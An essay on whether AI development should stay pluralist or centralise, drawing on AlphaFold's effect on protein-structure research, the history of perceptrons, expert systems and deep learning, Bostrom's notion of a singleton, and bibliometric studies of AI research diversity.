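# Pluralism versus centralisation in the development of advanced artificial intelligence

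## What it means for one AI system to displace the others

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have never agreed on one method. Since the 1950s they have tried to build thinking machines from logical rules, simulated neurons, theories of human psychology and much else. Pluralism is the continued pursuit of several independent attempts to build such machines, and also the view that this is desirable. Centralisation is the concentration of AI development in one attempt. The choice between the two depends on a possibility that becomes more likely as the machines improve. Somebody might build a general AI system, one that performs at or above expert human level across most intellectual tasks, and money, researchers and trust might then shift to it until work on the other attempts stops.

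Biologists have already seen something like this on a small scale. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and for half a century researchers tried to compute the shape from the chain. Every two years since 1994 they have compared their methods in a blind contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), by predicting structures that laboratories have not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat every other entry. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who had helped to judge the contest, wrote of "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, put the median agreement with experiment that year above 90 on a scale of 100.

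Anyone funding a rival method at the time had to decide whether to continue. The scores were a strong reason to stop. But the rivals had lost on single protein chains, and nobody yet knew whether the winning technique would work as well on RNA or drug binding. If a rival group broke up before this was known, the field would lose its know-how.

### Four things that can be one or many

People who say that one AI will displace the others may mean one research programme, one trained system, one development project or one running copy. A research programme is a long-running line of work with shared core assumptions and methods, such as neural networks or symbolic AI, which builds reasoning out of explicit rules. A trained system is a particular product of that work, with its own set of learned numbers. A development project is an organisation that builds systems, such as a company, university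 group or state agency. A running copy is one instance of a trained system, and a company can run thousands of copies of the same system at once for different users.

The number of projects and the number of systems often differ. Google DeepMind is one project with many systems. Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, as the laboratory's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). In protein prediction, there are many projects but something close to one system. In the 2024 contest, 110 research groups entered 200 methods, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the large majority incorporated some version of AlphaFold.

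A single project could also supply many competing sellers. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes a central artificial general intelligence (AGI) project that would do only the basic training and the safety tests. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. A government could also do nearly the reverse, and channel all its money through one agency that pays rival teams to try different methods.

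Copies are the easiest of the four to miscount. A million copies of one system share the same learned parameters, including any mistakes in them, but can look like a million opinions. Their answers may differ because users give them different instructions and the software usually picks its words with some randomness.

### How today's models are built, and who builds them

Today many companies work within one research programme. Nearly all leading general models are large language models, built in roughly the same way. Engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, usually in the transformer design that Google researchers published in 2017. They cut an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code into short pieces and train the network to predict the next piece. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the numbers slightly in the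 direction that would have improved the predictions. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, the company trains the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. It also gives the model many problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforces whatever led to a correct result. Finally, engineers connect the model to tools such as a search engine so that it can work through long tasks as an agent.

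The companies' models resemble one another partly because the companies share this recipe and train on much of the same public text. Staff also carry methods from one firm to the next. In June 2026 John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced a move from Google to Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues went too. Firms that compete on the same tasks also have little reason to build very different models. Earlier that year, Jumper had joined a Google team whose purpose was to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in programming, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

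*Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online survey that Wang still updates, describes 13 projects that aim at general intelligence. Wang uses ChatGPT to represent all large language models, reasoning that they are similar enough at that level of description. Wang also developed NARS, a competing reasoning system on the same list, but the grouping is hard to dispute at such a coarse level.

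The number of programmes depends on how finely one counts. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on researchers who have turned to "world models", which learn from space and motion rather than text, as language models do. One of them, Yann LeCun, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in backing according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). World models also generally run on neural networks, so they are a branch of the same programme as language models if that programme is defined by its use of neural networks, but a rival to it if it is defined by learning from text.

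As of December 2026, the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their best models held the top three places on Artificial Analysis' general index in mid-November. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had ranked Google first. Meta's best model was fourth that month on Arena, which ranks models by users' blind votes. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Arena ranking, also lists models from Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent.

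### Displacement, absorption, coexistence and dominance

A winning system can affect its rivals in several ways, and protein prediction since 2020 offers a case of each.

A programme is displaced when it loses funding, researchers or users because a rival succeeded. DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code, and by the 2022 CASP contest most groups had adopted it. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* found that the top five fully automated entries all built on AlphaFold2 and improved on the standard version. Older methods of modelling single chains had lost much of their following. Most of the groups that had used them carried on by changing methods, and CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026) still drew models from more than 100 research centres.

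A losing programme is absorbed when its methods survive as parts of the winner. Older computer programs fitted molecules together by calculating physical forces. In 2024 a group used one of these programs alongside several versions of AlphaFold to predict how antibodies attach to their targets, a task on which AlphaFold had struggled. The results were impressive by the standards of the field, though still poor on three of the eight targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell how much of the success came from the physics. Most claims of absorption will probably face the same doubt, because it is seldom clear how much each part of a combined method contributed.

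In coexistence, rival programmes continue side by side because neither beats the other at everything. For example, the 2024 contest included 42 RNA targets, and the best results from deep learning (many-layered neural networks, as in AlphaFold) were no better than those from traditional methods. Both did badly when no related structure was available as a template. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that laboratories have worked out far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, which leaves a neural network little to learn from. If so, the coexistence may last only until enough RNA structures are known. The best single entry already combined the two approaches.

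An AI system is dominant when people follow its judgement by default and no rival can effectively challenge it. AlphaFold meets the first condition. Fortune (2025) described it and its successors as almost as basic to biochemistry as microscopes and pipettes, and predicted structures are now good enough that experimenters sometimes use them to correct small errors in their own. It is less clear whether any rival can challenge AlphaFold. Some groups scored slightly higher than AlphaFold3 in 2024, but mostly by giving AlphaFold better inputs or running it more often, which hardly counts as an outside challenge. Laboratory experiments provide the independent check, because they can still show that a prediction is wrong.

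In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, the Harvard biologist Debora Marks said she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" On that account, AlphaFold's makers had finished their work and nothing had displaced it. But the Financial Times story, as relayed by 凤凰网科技, suggests that a general system drew people away from a specialised one. Over the previous year, DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work, some of it on Gemini, Google's general model. Its vice-president for research, Pushmeet Kohli, said the laboratory no longer organised its teams around single scientific problems and now concentrated on Gemini-driven systems to help scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

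Both are probably partly true. Contest scores for single proteins had stopped rising, so there was little left to win there. But CASP's co-founder John Moult told Scientific American that several related problems remained open, including how proteins change shape as they work, and DeepMind largely left those to others. Outside groups have since built their own versions of AlphaFold, and the public database remains online.

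### Why a dominant system need not be a singleton

Much of the worry about a single winning AI goes back to the idea of a "singleton", which is stronger than dominance. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency he describes could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

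AlphaFold has neither power. Biochemists around the world rely on it, but its owner could still break up the team behind it. The same could be true of a far more capable system. If every ministry and hospital consulted one general AI system and nearly always took its advice, that system would be dominant. But it would not be a singleton if a court could order changes to it, or if its maker could retrain it or switch it off. The maker would not be a singleton either, as long as it answered to a government that faced other governments.

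A singleton can exist without a dominant AI system, or any AI at all. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a moral code shared widely enough and enforced well enough to coordinate everyone's behaviour. A singleton may contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, and a superintelligent one might increase that variety if it found it useful, so many research programmes could flourish under a singleton.

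Dominance could nevertheless lead to a singleton. An agency with a decisive lead in AI might use it to stop everyone else from catching up, and Bostrom regards this as one plausible route. But the agency would still have to turn its lead into control over its rivals.

### Would it happen, would it be justified, would it be good?

Arguments about centralisation often fail to separate a prediction, a judgement about evidence and a judgement of value. Whether one system would displace the others depends on what funders, researchers and users would do after it succeeded, and they might abandon its rivals for bad reasons as easily as for good ones. Its success would justify displacement only if its record gave good grounds for thinking that the rivals had little left to offer.

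The case for letting one AI system displace other methods can vary within a single science. It was good for single protein chains, because by 2024 predictions for most proteins agreed with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. It was not good for RNA. A funder who had cut off the traditional RNA methods in 2020 because of the protein result would have lost methods that deep learning had still not beaten four years later.

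General intelligence is a harder case because there is no agreed test of which system has won. Wang sorts the existing projects by what they try to reproduce: the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the capability to solve problems, a set of mental functions, or a general principle of rationality. He argues that these goals "do not subsume each other" and that the best way to reach one is usually a poor way to reach the others. If a system solved more problems than any competitor, it would have won on capability, but a researcher who wanted to know how the brain produces thought could fairly say that it had not addressed that question. This objection may not matter to a funder who mainly wants new medicines, and that funder would have a stronger case for dropping the less capable systems.

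Whether displacement would be good is a separate question from whether it will happen. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, but says it could be good, bad or neutral. It could end arms races, but if it went bad, "a whole civilization goes bad" with it. Forethought separates the same two questions for development projects. In its note, it denies that a merger of Western projects is inevitable, and argues separately that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it calls this conclusion very uncertain. The objection to concentrated power does not depend on the quality of the science, since someone could accept that the losing programmes have nothing left to teach and still not want a single company to own the only system worth using.

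## How rival approaches to AI rose, fell and returned, 1956–2012

AI took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and its researchers soon formed two main camps. One pursued symbolic AI, while the other built the first neural networks, machines made of simplified neurons. Over the next half-century funders turned away from each camp at least once, usually on weaker evidence than the protein scores of 2020, and neural networks came back twice after most of their backers had left.

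Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a standard for judging such contests. He argued that a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members will not give up, and a protective belt of secondary hypotheses that they revise when predictions fail. Every programme has some failed predictions, so one failure alone does not condemn it. A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away awkward results. In AI, the closest equivalent to a new fact is a task that a machine performs for the first time, or performs better because of a change based on the programme's own ideas.

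Lakatos also warned that a degenerating programme can recover. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's was measured at about 35.5 times hydrogen's, and many chemists gave the idea up. A century later physicists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Lakatos concluded that a scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, as long as he admits how badly it is doing. But he thought that a foundation could reasonably refuse to fund such work. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that, without a time limit, scientists cannot use Lakatos's standard to decide when to quit.

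### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, and his sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research (ONR), presented his "perceptron" to the press in Washington in July 1958. Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer and showed it squares placed at random on the left or right of a field. It learned to tell left from right after thirty or forty squares, and identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine would eventually walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. Rosenblatt complained about the press coverage, but in 1959 he wrote that the machine was "capable of having original ideas".

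The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who later interviewed many of the people involved, points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) that the test suited the machine unusually well. The perceptron compared pictures by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors, so it could not have told triangles from squares of the same size if Rosenblatt had placed them at random. Rosenblatt knew this, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems with his machines.

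The hardware version, the Mark 1, had a 20-by-20 grid of sensors wired to 512 "association units", each of which received signals from at most 40 sensors. The association units fed eight output units. Each output unit multiplied each incoming signal by an adjustable weight, added up the results and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. After a wrong answer, the training procedure adjusted the weights to favour the right answer. Training changed only this last layer of connections. Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights could do a task, the procedure would find such a set in a finite number of steps.

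For some tasks, however, no such weights exist. The smallest example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which asks whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Take a unit with inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, that fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. To compute XOR it must meet four conditions:

- For inputs (0, 0) it must stay silent, so 0 ≤ t.
- For inputs (1, 0) it must fire, so w₁ > t.
- For inputs (0, 1) it must fire, so w₂ > t.
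- For inputs (1, 1) it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition.

One extra "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends a signal of −2 to the output unit. Each input also sends a signal of 1 directly to the output unit, which has a threshold of 0.5.

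| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Neural network researchers already knew that single-layer networks were limited, and J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate this in a review published in 1961. But they had no reliable way to train the hidden units in networks with more layers. When such a network gave a wrong answer, the error might have come from any of its weights, and nobody knew how much to adjust each one.

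### What Minsky and Papert proved and what they guessed

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of symbolic AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent several years studying the mathematics of these machines. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) covered much more than XOR. A machine like the Mark 1 can compute XOR for two points of its grid if both feed into a single association unit. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many points must feed into an association unit for a given task, and called this number the task's order.

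Some tasks have a low order. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, a paper on the same theory, gives convexity an order of three or less. A figure is not convex if there is a gap between two of its points, so each association unit can test two points and one between them, and the output unit only has to check that no unit has detected a gap. Parity, the task of telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even, is the worst case, because at least one unit must take input from the whole grid. Connectedness, the task of telling whether a figure is all in one piece, has no finite order, because the number of points a unit must take input from keeps growing with the grid.

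A simplified proof that a perceptron with only local views cannot detect connectedness uses the same contradiction as XOR. Suppose that each association unit sees only a small patch, and that a figure is too long for any patch to include both ends. The figure starts in two pieces. A change at either end alone joins them, but both changes together leave two pieces again. The output unit should classify a figure as connected only when its total input exceeds a threshold, so the starting total, s, must not exceed it. The left change adds a to the total and the right change adds b. Since no unit sees both ends, the two changes together add a + b. Each change alone must raise the total above the threshold, so a and b must both be positive, and s + a + b exceeds the threshold too. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the final two-piece figure as connected.

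These results are theorems, and they still hold. But Minsky and Papert offered no theorem about networks with several trained layers, only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that testing this judgement was an important research problem, and that somebody might yet find a powerful learning theorem.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at parity and connectedness too. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd number of dots. He also wrote that perceptron researchers had always seen the single-layer machine as only a first step. Both replies were fair, but a sceptical funder would have wanted a method for training deeper networks, which Block did not have.

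### Why the money had already gone

By the time the book appeared, two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had tried repeatedly to train networks with several layers and failed. It then applied its learning rule to filtering signals, and versions of the rule later cancelled echoes on telephone lines and in modems. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks around 1966. It hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and built a mobile robot called Shakey.

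Rosenblatt carried on, but he could not pay for the large machines he wanted. Marvin Denicoff of ONR told Olazaran that his office could give only about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. ARPA had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out, because he was not promising useful applications. Congress was also beginning to demand that military research serve military needs. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

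By Lakatos's standard, the perceptron programme had stalled by the mid-1960s, and a funder had reasonable grounds for spending less on it. The problem was that American AI had so few funders. By one estimate that Olazaran cites, ARPA supplied about 75% of American money for AI from 1964 to 1974, so its preferences largely determined which research got funded in the country. Neural network research held up better in Europe, where Teuvo Kohonen, David Willshaw and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, continued to work on it, often in close contact with psychology or neuroscience. Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari also continued neural network research in Japan.

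### How a book about one layer became a refutation

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how people came to remember the book *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks could not work. Olazaran argues that this "official" history developed alongside symbolic AI, which by then controlled the funding and the leading laboratories. The history helped to justify that dominance by presenting the only rival approach as having failed on mathematical grounds. Supporters of neural networks rewrote it when the approach returned in the late 1980s.

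Papert (1988) broadly agreed in *One AI or Many?* that the book had been misread. He wrote that readers had taken it as proof that the whole approach was dead, although it demonstrated "something much less than this". He blamed a scientific culture in which people looked for the mechanism that was best at everything, while he and Minsky had asked which tasks a given mechanism was good for. But he also admitted to some hostility, and said that part of their motive was to stop money and effort going into misguided applications. Minsky had been blunter in 1981, telling an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those".

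The misreading has lasted. DARPA's 1988 study reported that the agency had largely abandoned neural networks after Minsky and Papert pointed out the XOR problem. Zhang (2023), in *A Historical Interaction Between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, still attributes to them the claim that perceptrons cannot compute XOR "even with multiple layers", which the table above disproves. Minsky seems to have expected such misreadings, as Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, quotes his 1994 remark that the book was "often cited but never read".

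Olazaran's thesis makes the stronger claim that nothing intrinsic made Minsky and Papert's case better than their opponents'. His own interviews count against this. Widrow told Olazaran he had stopped working on neural networks largely because he could not train more than one layer, and the Stanford Research Institute group described the same obstacle. The technical failure was real, though the politics of funding explain why the verdict covered every kind of neural network and lasted so long.

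### Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation

Symbolic AI also suffered setbacks in the 1970s, when the British and American governments cut funding for robotics, including Shakey. It recovered through expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Luger (2025), in *Current AI*, explains the method with a toy program that diagnoses faulty cars. The program starts from a possible conclusion, such as bad spark plugs, and finds a rule that would support it, in this case that the engine is getting petrol and will turn over. It then checks each condition using other rules, such as one stating that the engine is getting petrol if there is some in the tank and in the carburettor. When no rule can settle a condition, the program asks the user. If the user asks the reason for a question, the program can show the rule behind it, an explanation that a neural network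 could not provide.

DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965, used this kind of knowledge to work out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. MYCIN, a medical diagnosis program, never went into use, but Zhang describes it as the foundation for a later general-purpose system. By the early 1980s companies were buying expert systems for many kinds of work.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) made the largest single bet on the future of this work. Its Fifth Generation project, begun in 1982, aimed to build a new kind of computer around logic programming. A logic program is a set of axioms, and running it means proving a statement from them. For example, a programmer can write that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then list who is a parent of whom. The computer finds somebody's grandparents by searching for a proof. MITI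 wanted machines that would search on many processors at once and perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical steps a second. An ordinary workstation of the time performed about 100,000.

Olazaran puts the size of Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project at $850 million at its launch. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports an investment of ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, from 1982 to 1992, and a staff of around 100 young engineers. Neither sum was large for the industry, since IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982. Foreign governments reacted more to Japan's success in cars and electronics than to any result in logic programming. The United States spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative over the following decade, and Britain set up the Alvey Programme, though both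 covered much more than logic.

The project's engineers built working technology in the form of five parallel machines, a database, a theorem prover and a program for legal reasoning. But they ran into a conflict between logic and parallel computing. In ordinary logic programming, a computer that follows one rule to a dead end goes back and tries another. This is awkward with hundreds of processors working at once, so the project's language made the computer commit to one applicable rule and discard the alternatives. As a result, programs could miss answers that followed from their own axioms. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations improved so quickly that they overtook the special machines, and the project ended without commercial success.

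In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the British computer scientist Philip Treleaven judged the project more kindly. He thought the plan was the most valuable part, because MITI had gathered leading experts, built a consensus about the future and passed it on to industry. That is a real benefit if the consensus is right, but this one led Japan's most prominent computing project towards a design that hardly anybody bought. MITI's next large programme made room for neural networks.

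The approaches that lost out were mostly absorbed into ordinary software, not into the neural networks that later replaced them at the head of AI research. Luger gives the example of the hierarchies that symbolic researchers devised in the 1960s to represent knowledge, in which a canary inherits the properties of birds. Similar hierarchies are now a basic part of many programming languages. The name "expert systems" went out of fashion, and some makers sold them as "rule engines" instead.

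Lakatos's standard helps to explain the decline. Luger counts it as an advantage that programmers can replace a faulty rule with a better one. That is progress if the new rule also gets other cases right. If it fixes only the case that went wrong, the list of rules grows but the program handles new cases no better, which is close to what Lakatos meant by degeneration. Luger also reports the common criticism that such programs adapt poorly when the world changes. Nobody has since revived the special logic machines, so their rejection has lasted longer than the perceptron's. But the project tested logic programming together with a particular kind of hardware, and its failure is weaker evidence against the logic than against the machines.

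### Neural networks return and lose again

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the missing training procedure, backpropagation, in Nature. Paul Werbos had described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed. Backpropagation requires replacing the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve. A small change to a weight in a threshold unit usually leaves the output unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the weight should go up or down. With a smooth curve, any small change to a weight slightly changes the output. The algorithm starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the error would change with each weight. It then changes every weight w by −η(∂E/∂w), where E is the error and η is a small step size, and repeats.

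A network trained in this way learned XOR, but slowly. Papert noted that it needed 2,232 repetitions to learn four cases, and thought the new movement exaggerated the power of its methods. Minsky and Papert were right that the kind of theorem they had asked for was still missing, since backpropagation has no general guarantee of finding the best weights. But the networks often learned useful things, and Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgement" turned out to be wrong.

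Interest then grew fast. About 1,500 people came to the first big neural network conference, in San Diego in 1987. The next year a DARPA study proposed spending $390 million over eight years, and the manager who had sponsored it called the technology more important than the atom bomb. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months. Fields, its deputy director of research, called the programme a gamble on the belief that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance", and admitted that no theory yet supported this. The programme also aimed to make comparisons that would have been useful in the 1960s, testing neural networks against symbolic AI and other methods on the same problems, such as continuous speech recognition.

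In the 1990s neural networks lost ground again to statistical methods, the most popular of which was the support vector machine. It describes each example by a fixed set of features and finds the boundary that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. It is a descendant of the single-layer perceptron, with a clever way of handling very large sets of features. It had a well-developed theory and a training procedure that always found the single best solution, both of which multilayer networks lacked. On the modest data sets of the time it often performed as well as those networks or better, so researchers had good reason to switch.

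Neural networks survived partly because they had a few practical uses and some patient funders. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories built one that read handwritten amounts on cheques, and banks used it widely. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) had helped to bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it backed a small programme he directed, which paid for LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others to meet and work together when many reviewers had little interest in the subject. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues showed how to train deep networks one layer at a time, and the name "deep learning" caught on.

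Informed observers still could not tell that anything important was about to happen. *Four Paths to AI* (Connell and Livingston, 2007) catalogued 19 approaches, including more elaborate logic, emotion, evolution, robot bodies and quantum physics. Neural networks appeared near the end, in a group of methods that copy nature without a theory of why it works. Connell, of IBM, and Livingston, a psychologist at Vassar College, wrote that it was "difficult to place bets" on any of the approaches, a difficulty that had largely gone five years later. They cited Lakatos to support cataloguing them and watching where progress was being made.

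### ImageNet 2012

ImageNet is a collection of millions of hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest in which programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which none was correct. The best entry had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Both winners fed features that researchers had designed by hand into a statistical classifier.

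In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the ImageNet contest with a deep neural network, now known as AlexNet, which had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used the older approach, had an error rate of 26.2%. Extra training pictures helped AlexNet slightly. With only the contest's own data, its error rate was 16.4%.

The network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture. It could therefore recognise an object wherever it appeared, which the perceptron of 1958 could not do. Rosenblatt had already studied a related idea, in which detectors for the same feature at different positions would all activate one unit in the next layer, and Fukushima and LeCun had since made such designs work. The 2012 network differed mainly in the size of its data set, a few improvements in training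 and the use of two graphics cards fast enough to adjust 60 million weights. Rich Sutton later argued that methods that can use more computing power have a general advantage, which he called the "bitter lesson".

Of the four episodes, this was the clearest case of a progressive programme overtaking a stalled one. The older methods had improved by less than three points in 2011 and then stopped. Neural networks cut the remaining error by about two fifths in one year by getting larger, the approach Fields had gambled on in 1988. All entrants had the same rules and pictures, so rivals could not easily explain the result away. Most of the losers adopted the winning method, as the protein-folding groups did after AlphaFold2, and within a year deep networks dominated the leading entries. The verdict has lasted, since today's language models belong to the same programme.

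### How much weight the precedents can bear

Many people concluded around 1970 that neural networks were a dead end, and many reached a similar conclusion around 2000. Both conclusions were wrong. Someone who wanted to close every losing programme today would have to explain why such judgements are more reliable now.

But the comebacks people remember are a biased sample. Historians study the perceptron closely because its descendants won. Analogue computers lost to digital ones at about the same time, around 1965, and did not return to general use, and few people now ask whether funders gave up on them too soon. Connell and Livingston's list of 19 approaches gives a fairer impression because they wrote it before the outcome was known. Of the 19, neural networks have plainly succeeded. So has learning from reward, which developers now use to train neural networks, and arguably so has learning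 from written text. Most of the rest have had no comparable success, although several of the categories overlap and some may still succeed. A funder who supported all 19 would have spent much of the money on approaches that have so far led to little.

It is also unclear how much the early verdicts held back progress. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the 1960s. Denicoff thought it too easy to assume that more money would have brought more progress. Both may have been defending their own decisions. Backpropagation needed no advanced electronics, and a few more researchers in the 1970s might well have found it or noticed Werbos's thesis. AlexNet, however, needed millions of labelled photographs and cheap, fast chips, which no amount of support for neural networks would have produced in 1975.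 Keeping a handful of people at work was probably worth far more than it cost, but the history gives much weaker support for funding every losing programme as generously as the winning one.

This history is limited as a guide to advanced AI mainly because none of the earlier dominant approaches produced a general system. Symbolic programs could play chess and prove theorems but could not learn to read handwriting, and AlexNet could label a photograph but could not hold a conversation. Each dominant approach therefore left work for its rivals, which kept them in use. Widrow's learning rule was used in modems, expert systems continued to run business rules, and neural networks read cheques until better hardware arrived. A general AI system might do most of that work itself, leaving rival approaches without the uses that once sustained them. It might also be able to finish developing a neglected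 method in a week. The events of 1956 to 2012 do not show which of these effects would matter more.

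## How varied AI research is today

In the 2010s, deep learning brought rapid advances in image recognition, speech recognition, translation and game playing, and some researchers feared that it would crowd out every other approach. Counting what researchers publish is one rough way to check whether it did.

For *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website where scientists share research before peer review. They picked out the AI papers by category and vocabulary. An algorithm then grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, and the researchers removed the generic ones, leaving 557.

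They measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends only on how evenly the papers are spread across topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, Σpᵢ², and a higher total means more concentration. The Rao–Stirling index also depends on how different the topics are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results, Σpᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ. Two topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. Weitzman's measure does not use shares. It arranges the topics in a family tree and adds up the distances at which the branches join, so a topic with ten papers counts as much as one with ten thousand.

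Suppose that a field has two similar neural network topics, 0.1 apart, and a theorem-proving topic that is 0.9 from both.

| Measure | Each topic has a third of the papers | Neural networks have 49% each, theorem proving 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared shares | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Rao–Stirling | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Weitzman | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If researchers all but abandon theorem proving, the Rao–Stirling index falls by four fifths and Weitzman's measure does not move.

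By the first two measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of choosing papers and topics, and mostly found the same rise and plateau, with a decline at the end in some versions. So AI research had stopped broadening, a weaker finding than the paper's title suggests, although topics close to symbolic AI, such as automated theorem proving, lost share.

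Papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest on every measure. The evidence about individual organisations is weaker. Among 188 organisations, companies were narrower in all twelve estimates for balance and Rao–Stirling diversity, but only three of those estimates were statistically significant. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft. Narrowness may have as much to do with working at the forefront of the field as with working for a company.

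### What later counts add

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 journal and conference papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. Inequality between topics fell until about 2012 and then rose, and they tentatively attribute the rise to deep learning. Their turning point comes five years before Klinger's plateau, probably because the samples differ. About 94% of Klinger's AI papers date from after 2012, while Zhou's sample includes decades of journal articles, which lean towards older subjects such as fuzzy logic and expert systems.

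Neither data set reaches the boom in language models that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers it, using 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or from less than 4% of all papers in 2022 to about 19% in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, went from almost none before 2021 to 2,101 in 2025.

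Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that research is consolidating around fewer themes, most clearly at ACL, the main conference on language processing. But not all older lines of research have shrunk. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, kept a share of about 6% of papers over the period, because the number of papers on it grew almost ninefold while the conferences grew eightfold. Much of that work may now serve the post-training of language models.

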